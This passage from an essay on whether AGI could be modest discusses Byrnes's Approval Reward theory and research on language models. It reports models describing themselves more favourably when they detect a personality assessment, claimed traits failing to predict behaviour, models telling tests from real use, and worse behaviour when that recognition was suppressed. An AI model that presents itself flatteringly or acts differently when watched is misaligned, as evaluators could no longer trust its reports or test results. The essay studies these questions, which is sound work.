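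Another of Byrnes's examples suggests how a gentler kind of modesty might develop. He thinks people learn from experience that compassionate people are good to have around, come to admire compassion, and end up proud of their own. People might learn to admire modesty in the same way, after spending enough time with someone who belittles them. But an AGI that nobody could belittle or push aside would not have that experience, so its programmers would have to find some other experience that taught it to admire modesty.

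The theory's use of pride is also awkward. On this theory, an AGI would stay modest in private because it enjoyed thinking of itself as modest, which is the habit Evagrius warned his monks about. If modesty means not dwelling on one's good qualities, an agent that checked its self-image thousands of times a day could hardly be modest. It might still treat people well, and most people would care more about that than about its modesty.

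Several AGIs might keep one another modest by levelling, as people do in a forager band, but one of Byrnes's suggestions could get in the way. A reader had objected that Approval Reward might sustain the punishment of norm-breakers but could not have started it, since nobody earns approval for punishing until people already connect punishment with good values. Byrnes answered that punishment begins when people see somebody who makes their lives worse as an enemy. AGIs built to regard everyone as a friend would lack this motive to punish. They might follow a humility norm themselves but do nothing about an AGI that broke it, unless they worked out that the AGI was dangerous.

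### Present language models

Nobody can yet test a brain-like AGI, but researchers have tested large language models, which learn largely by predicting human-written text. In 2024, Aadesh Salecha and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to several of them. When a model saw enough questions at once to infer that somebody was assessing its personality, it described itself more favorably, as more outgoing and less neurotic. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. This resembles self-enhancement for an audience, although calling oneself calm and friendly is not the same as claiming to be better than others.

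*The Personality Illusion* (2025), by Pengrui Han and colleagues, also found that the traits models claimed did not reliably predict how they behaved in tasks. Giving a model a different persona changed its description of itself but had little consistent effect on what it did. A model's claim to be humble is therefore weak evidence that it will act humbly. In the same year, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Anthropic then suppressed the internal activity that seemed to represent this recognition in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model sometimes behaved worse. That result is closer to Glaucon's question, though the bad behaviour wasn't boasting.

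Developers also publish documents describing the character they want their models to have. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be humble about the limits of its understanding, use power with restraint, and be willing to refuse power it should not have. It says that Claude should behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, and that its sense of security should not depend on approval. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, says its models should not flatter users or pursue resources or their own survival as ends in themselves. These documents are evidence of what the companies want, but they can't show that training has achieved it.

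Even a model that met these standards would be weak evidence about brain-like AGI. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes says that language models behave somewhat as if they had Approval Reward because they learned by imitating people who have it. A brain-like AGI would not learn the drive this way and would lack it unless its programmers wrote it into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do. Some pessimists think the models' good behavior is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side because he doesn't expect language models to become AGI, though many researchers disagree with him about that. Current models are also still subject to enforcement, since developers train them on people's ratings and can retrain or withdraw a model that behaves badly.
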